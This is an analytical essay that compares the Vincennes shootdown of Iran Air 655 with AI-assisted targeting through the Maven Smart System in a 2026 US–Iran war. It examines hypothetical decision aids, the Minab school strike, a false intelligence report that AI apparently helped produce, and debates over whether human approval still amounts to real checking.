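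The altitude trend would have been more useful than the altitude alone. By Hutchins and colleagues' rule of thumb, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat, one below 10,000 feet is more of a potential threat, and one in between is hard to judge. Flight 655 was below 10,000 feet until about 0652:25 and between 10,000 and 20,000 feet after that.

A trend alert would cause false alarms, because every airliner descends to land. A crew that kept seeing "descending" beside harmless aircraft would soon ignore the alert.

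The second aid would check where the military code came from. It could receive each code from the identification supervisor's panel, along with his distance setting for the query gate. At 0650 the gate was still over the airfield, about 13 miles beyond the aircraft, so software with this information would have marked the code as probably belonging to something else.

Nobody knows exactly when the supervisor saw the code. At 0648 the gap was only about three miles, so a loosely set check would have accepted the reading. The check could also hide a real attack. If a fighter answered one query and then switched off its transponder, the crew would see a single military code marked "unconfirmed" and might dismiss it.

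A program that checked the flight schedule could have produced an answer at 0647 or 0648, but the answer would have depended on how long a delay it allowed for. The airliner was due out at 0620Z and left 27 minutes late. A program that allowed for 15 minutes would have found no match, just as the crew did, while one that allowed for 30 would have displayed "Iran Air 655."

Adding data on the fighters' habits could have made the result worse. The F-14 patrol's usual starting time was only 13 minutes after the airliner took off, so a program that chose the closest time would have identified the airliner as an F-14.

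An attacker could also use the timetable by taking off when an airliner was due, following its corridor and sending a civilian code. Allowing for longer flight delays would help the program recognize real airliners, but it would also give an attacker more time to pass for one.

The last aid is a trained classifier that combines all this evidence into one probability. The third program that Ozkan and colleagues describe did this by multiplying odds, as the table does. The table's weights are invented, though the one for flying in an air corridor has a rough basis. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that air corridors covered more than half the Gulf. An aircraft that ignored them would therefore be inside one about half the time, so being in a corridor favors an airliner by 2 to 1 at most.

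| Time (Z) | New information | Assumed weight | Chance of an airliner, military code counted | Chance of an airliner, military code excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Takeoff from a field with one airliner and one fighter patrol due | Even | 50% | 50% |
| 0648 | Departure time closer to the patrol's | 2 to 1 for a fighter | 33% | 33% |
| 0648 | Civilian code 6760 | 4 to 1 for an airliner | 67% | 67% |
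| 0649 | Inside the air corridor | 2 to 1 for an airliner | 80% | 80% |
| 0650 | Military code 1100 | 100 to 1 for a fighter | 4% | 80% |
| 0652 | Five minutes of climbing at under 400 knots | 3 to 1 for an airliner | 11% | 92% |

The classifier weights the military code heavily because airliners did not carry the equipment to send it. It would have put the probability of a fighter at 96% at 0650 and still at 89% two minutes before Rogers turned the key. If the source check had removed the code first, the classifier would have put the probability of an airliner at 92%.

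The program that Ozkan and colleagues built could then have carried the error over to later flights. When a flight ended, the program added its observations to its records, weighted by the final probability it had assigned to each type of aircraft. If it had given Flight 655 an 89% chance of being a fighter, it would have counted most of the airliner's behavior as typical of fighters, and it would have rated the next airliner out of Bandar Abbas as slightly more hostile.

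The researchers warned that an adversary could mislead the program by repeatedly flying harmless routes before one attack, though they thought this would fool human experts too. They also tested the program on hijacked airliners, scoring it by how far its probabilities were from the truth. A perfect program would score 0, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.5. The program scored 0.411 without hijackings in its training data, and adding them improved the score only to 0.403.

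Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data, and that operators do not always notice. Training data for a classifier drawn from ordinary weeks in the Gulf would have included few examples of an airliner flying toward a gun battle.

### Could an aid have bought any time?

Crowe wrote that Aegis "could not lengthen the Captain's decision time," and these aids could not have done so either. The aircraft had taken off from a nearby airfield and was approaching at five to six miles a minute, and Rogers learned of it less than four minutes before he decided to fire. The aids also could not have undone his choice to fight the boats beneath an airway.

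The reply is that some of the time was lost inside the ship, since Rogers first heard of a possible threat more than three minutes after the radar had detected the aircraft. A schedule match at 0648 would have come two minutes before anyone announced an F-14, and the crew might then have treated the military code as the anomaly. The TADMUS experiment offers some support for this, since the prototype helped teams recognize important contacts mainly in the earlier parts of a mission.

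A schedule aid might have been useful even before takeoff. When Rogers asked for permission to fire on the boats at 0639, Flight 655 was already 19 minutes late for takeoff. If his screen had shown that an airliner to Dubai had not yet left, he would have known that one might soon fly toward his ship. He might have fought anyway, but his crew would have been expecting an airliner. The aid would have required only a timetable, a clock and a radar watch on the airfield, with no AI.

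Early information helps only if someone takes it in. In the TADMUS experiment, officers were looking at the prototype in 66% of observers' checks, and they were not under fire. On Vincennes, the captain was watching the boats and the adviser was talking on the radio. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that earlier decision aids had often added to the user's burden. A spoken alert on net 15 would have added traffic to a circuit that was already failing.

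People may also see the information and not change their minds. *Air Threat Assessment*, later Navy research by Liebhaber and Feher, found that people judging air threats compared each aircraft with a mental template and did not switch templates when the data conflicted with it, according to a summary by Ozkan and colleagues. A crew member who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 could have read "climbing" and decided that it was gaining height before an attack.

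Even the better result in the table gives about a one in thirteen chance that the aircraft was a fighter. A captain who remembered Stark and had only seconds to decide might have fired at those odds.

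## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war compared with the Vincennes

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes in 1988, American forces had software that proposed targets, the Maven Smart System, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, a town near Bandar Abbas, the city Flight 655 had taken off from. The strike quickly became the main example in arguments about AI targeting, though people still dispute whether AI contributed to it.

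### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the software company Palantir became its main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the Smart System as the platform on which officers see the results of AI analysis and act on them. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for it in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

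Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. Once a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Maven also generates plans for the strike, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

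Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, is used inside Maven, but reports differ on what it does there. The Stanford Daily's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven, powered partly by Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Both reports could be true, and the difference between a point of interest and a target matters only if someone properly examines the point of interest before making it a target.

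*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying during the war that "the final decision is always made by a human." Cooper described who approves a strike but not what that person sees before approving it, which turned out to matter more on the Vincennes.

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before, according to CSIS. By Harding's count, they carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, an average of 500 a day. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could take longer because many people work at once and planners had probably chosen many fixed targets long before the war.

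It is also unclear how many of the thousand targets Maven found. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while CSIS says only that it helped to strike them. Maven could have helped with every strike without identifying any targets if it only sorted an existing list and matched each entry to a missile.

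The better evidence for Maven's speed comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller cell may also leave fewer people in a position to notice a mistake, but how much checking was lost depends on what the 2,000 were doing. If most of them copied data between systems, they may have checked very little.

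### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

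A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school during class hours. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, puts the death toll at 157 or more in an assessment it updated on 8 October. Iran says at least 168 people died, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Most of the dead were children.

Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* summarizes Times reporting that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command. RUSI, a British defense institute, described the data as roughly nine years out of date. One reason may be that the agency had long focused more on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, than on Iran's navy.

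The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but that the people preparing the strike never saw the note. Investigators identified the missed note and unconnected computer systems as the two central failures.

These details come from officials and leaks, because the Pentagon has been slow to publish anything. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a preliminary military finding that an American "targeting error" had caused the strike. The full investigation reached Central Command in April. An official later said the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

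In early July, AP (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame for the Iran school strike nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. Lawmakers demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

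### Did AI contribute?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Unnamed officials had already told The New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from old information. A former senior defense official cautioned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, since the site had probably been on American target lists for years.

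On the other side, a commentary in Lawfare argues that feeding bad information into a target-selection system is likely what led to the strike.

The officials who played down AI in March spoke before the investigation was finished, so their statements cannot settle the question. They also worked for an organization with a stake in the answer, since the deputy defense secretary had ordered on 9 March that Maven become a permanent program with its own place in the budget. This motive is a reason to check their statements against the records, but it doesn't show that the statements were false. The Navy had a similar motive to protect Aegis in 1988, and the tapes still largely bore out its account.

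Part of the disagreement is about what "AI's role" means. If the building was on a list years before the war, Maven probably did not discover it and mistake it for a barracks. But Maven could still have picked it from the list, given it a high priority or supplied the coordinates. It could also have let planners get through so many targets that nobody looked closely at this one. The denials are much more convincing about whether Maven discovered and misidentified the building than about these other possibilities.

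### The report about a Chinese ship

AI's involvement is clearer in a case where nobody fired. In the spring of 2026, during the war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning a response. The report was false, and AI had helped to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story that relies on unnamed sources.

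Once the report was circulating, people could take it for established fact, like the "F-14" label in 1988. The mistake may have been different, though. The military code picked up by the Vincennes was probably a genuine signal, but a program that writes text can produce a confident claim with no observation behind it. If that happened here, anyone tracing the claim would have discovered immediately that it had no source.

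Planners also have far more time with a ship than with an approaching aircraft. Flight 655 was in the air for seven minutes, while a ship at 15 knots needs 24 hours to cover 360 nautical miles.

### Lindsay's comparison

In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the university and a former naval intelligence officer, discusses the Vincennes alongside the 2026 war. He cites the 1988 shootdown as an earlier case while discussing automation bias in AI targeting. His broader argument, that digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them, fits the Vincennes better than automation bias does, because the crew mostly believed one another.

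He also mentions the shootdown in his essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (2026), but his main comparison there is with the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Chinese diplomats had told the State Department that they had moved, but nobody entered the new address in the military's database. Analysts mistook the embassy for a Yugoslav arms bureau a few hundred yards away. Several agencies reviewed and approved the target, but they repeated the CIA's original mistake. Almost everything on the briefing slide was correct, including the casualty estimate, and the only error was identifying the building as the arms bureau.

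Lindsay suspects that Minab happened in much the same way, though he says he is speculating. In his reconstruction, the whole base had a single entry in a target database, with an aim point on the building that later became the school. Reviewers repeatedly passed the entry as part of a contingency plan, because leaving an assessment alone is easier than changing it. He writes that Maven and Claude may have made the rush to a thousand targets possible, but he doubts that AI caused this mistake. The 2019 note, which came to light after he wrote, fits his account well, since the correct information existed inside the government but did not reach the target file.

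### What the cases share

The Minab and Vincennes cases have a good deal in common, though Lindsay does not compare them step by step. In both, people applied information that was true of one thing to another. The Vincennes crew attributed to the airliner a transponder code that was probably another aircraft's, and the planners in 2026 attributed to a school a military use that had ended about a decade earlier. More accurate sensors would not have corrected either mistake. At Minab, the target file needed a date by which someone had to review it.

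People then treated the labels as more authoritative as they passed them along. The crew soon dropped the "possible" from "possible F-14," and the label on the school went from an intelligence agency to Central Command and then into a strike plan. Unlike a voice circuit, a target file also keeps a record of its reviews, which can mislead because an analyst who only glances at the old entry can leave the same mark of approval as one who studies new images.

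In each case someone correctly doubted the target before the attack. Rogers at least heard the officer who suggested the aircraft was commercial, while the people planning the Minab strike apparently did not know that anyone had doubts. Neither organization had made anyone responsible for resolving such doubts before an attack.

The two cases differ most in time pressure. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide and believed he could lose his ship if he waited. The pressure on the planners in 2026 came from the number of targets and from a schedule that Lindsay thinks political leaders had brought forward. A building could not move into range and attack them, so delaying one strike by a day to check the target would probably have lost only some surprise, and only if the target was real.

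The closest parallel is approval without an independent check, though the evidence for Minab is incomplete. Specialists can compare old and new satellite images of a site, which here would have shown the new walls and a separate entrance. According to Semafor, it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Without one, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, which would have put them in much the same position as Rear Admiral Less in 1988.

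Witnesses raised this problem in Congress on 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published its story about the Chinese ship. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Approving a target takes one click, while authenticating it means checking that what is at the coordinates matches the description in the file. Faster software speeds up approval much more than authentication, unless someone builds it to do both.

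### Where the comparison fails

The Vincennes fired at a moving aircraft in what its captain believed was self-defense, whereas the missile at Minab was part of a planned attack on a fixed site. The Americans had years to check that site, and the evidence was on the school's own website. Time pressure is therefore a much weaker excuse in 2026, and the remedy is easier, since an analyst at a desk could have done the check months earlier.

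Rogers and his crew had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code in the same room, whereas Lindsay thinks the crew that launched the Tomahawk probably had no idea what it would hit. A last-minute check aboard the ship, which might have saved Flight 655, would have been nearly useless at Minab, because the error was already in the coordinates.

The software also differs, because Maven's models propose an identification and Aegis did not. A person using Maven can therefore accept a computer's wrong label, the mistake that Singer and Kania wrongly attributed to the Vincennes crew. Minab may not be an example, since the label there appears to have come from people.

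There is also much less public evidence about Minab. In 1988 the Pentagon published its findings on the Vincennes, with second-by-second data, within seven weeks. For Minab there is no public record of what Maven displayed, who looked at it or for how long. Until there is, anyone who cites the school as proof that AI targeting fails, or that only people failed, is guessing at the most important facts.

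### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out its view of AI targeting tools before the war in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, alongside a study it had commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It does not ask armies to give them up. Software can help commanders meet their legal duty to assess the information available to them, but people must make the legal judgments, such as whether an object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. In the ICRC's view, relying on one system's output alone to decide that something is a military target is unlikely to meet that duty.

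Its main concern is that the human becomes a "rubber stamp." Holland Michel argues that when one program combines several steps that people used to do separately, the user can only accept or reject the finished plan. The user must then decide whether to trust the system, which gets harder as the system takes on more steps. Maven combines steps in this way. The Pentagon's AI chief boasted in March that it had replaced eight or nine systems, and that people had previously moved detections between them by hand.

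The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge an output, check it against another source and have time to think. It notes that the US Army has recognized "tactical patience," or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) ties the strike to the related legal duty to verify targets. Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also uses Minab to examine how AI strains the law.

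Holland Michel's study, based on expert interviews and published research, gives good reasons to expect rubber-stamping but does not measure how often it happens. The second source would also have to be independent of the first, unlike in the Belgrade reviews.

### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

Supporters of these tools reply that people without them make terrible mistakes, and Minab may be their best example. The reported failures were an old label, an unread note and computer systems that were not connected. Maven is meant to connect such systems. Its founding director, the retired Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. A program that compared each target with recent images and public websites could have marked the school for review, and its checks would not have become less thorough after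 several hundred targets.

The Lawfare commentary makes a qualified version of this argument. It says the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only the institutional commitment. It also warns that AI can magnify old errors by letting each operator engage more targets.

If one in every 500 entries on a target list were wrong (an invented figure), a force striking 100 targets a day would make a mistake about once every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would make two mistakes a day, and the software would have to remove nine-tenths of the errors to bring the number back to one every five days.

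Faster targeting could lead to more mistakes if it makes the target list longer. Even if the list stays the same, a slower campaign leaves time to learn from mistakes. If the first wrong target comes to light after five days, planners can recheck the hundreds that remain. On 28 February, American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets before most people had heard of the school.

Supporters' evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. CSIS's analysts write that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor, but the exercise they cite compared the output of two targeting cells, and their other figures cover users, data sources and targets struck. None of these figures compares the number of civilians harmed per strike with and without the software, which supporters would need to make their case.
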